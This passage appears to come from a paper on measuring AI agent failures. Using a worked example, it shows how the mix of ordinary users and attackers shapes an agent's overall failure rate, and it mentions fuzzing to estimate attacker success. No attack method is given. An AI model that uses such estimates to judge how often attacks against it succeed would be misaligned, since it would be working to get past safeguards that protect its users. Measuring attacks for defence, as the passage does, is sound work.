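The failure rate also depends heavily on who the users are. *SCARCE* (2026) treats them as a large population of mostly harmless users with a few attackers. Suppose an agent fails in one of every million runs by ordinary users and in half of the runs by attackers. If attackers account for 0.1% of runs, the overall failure rate is about 0.05%, and nearly all the failures come from attackers. If they account for 0.01%, the rate drops to about 0.005%, even though the agent is the same. A fuzzer such as VeriGrey can help estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed, but not how many attackers there will be.
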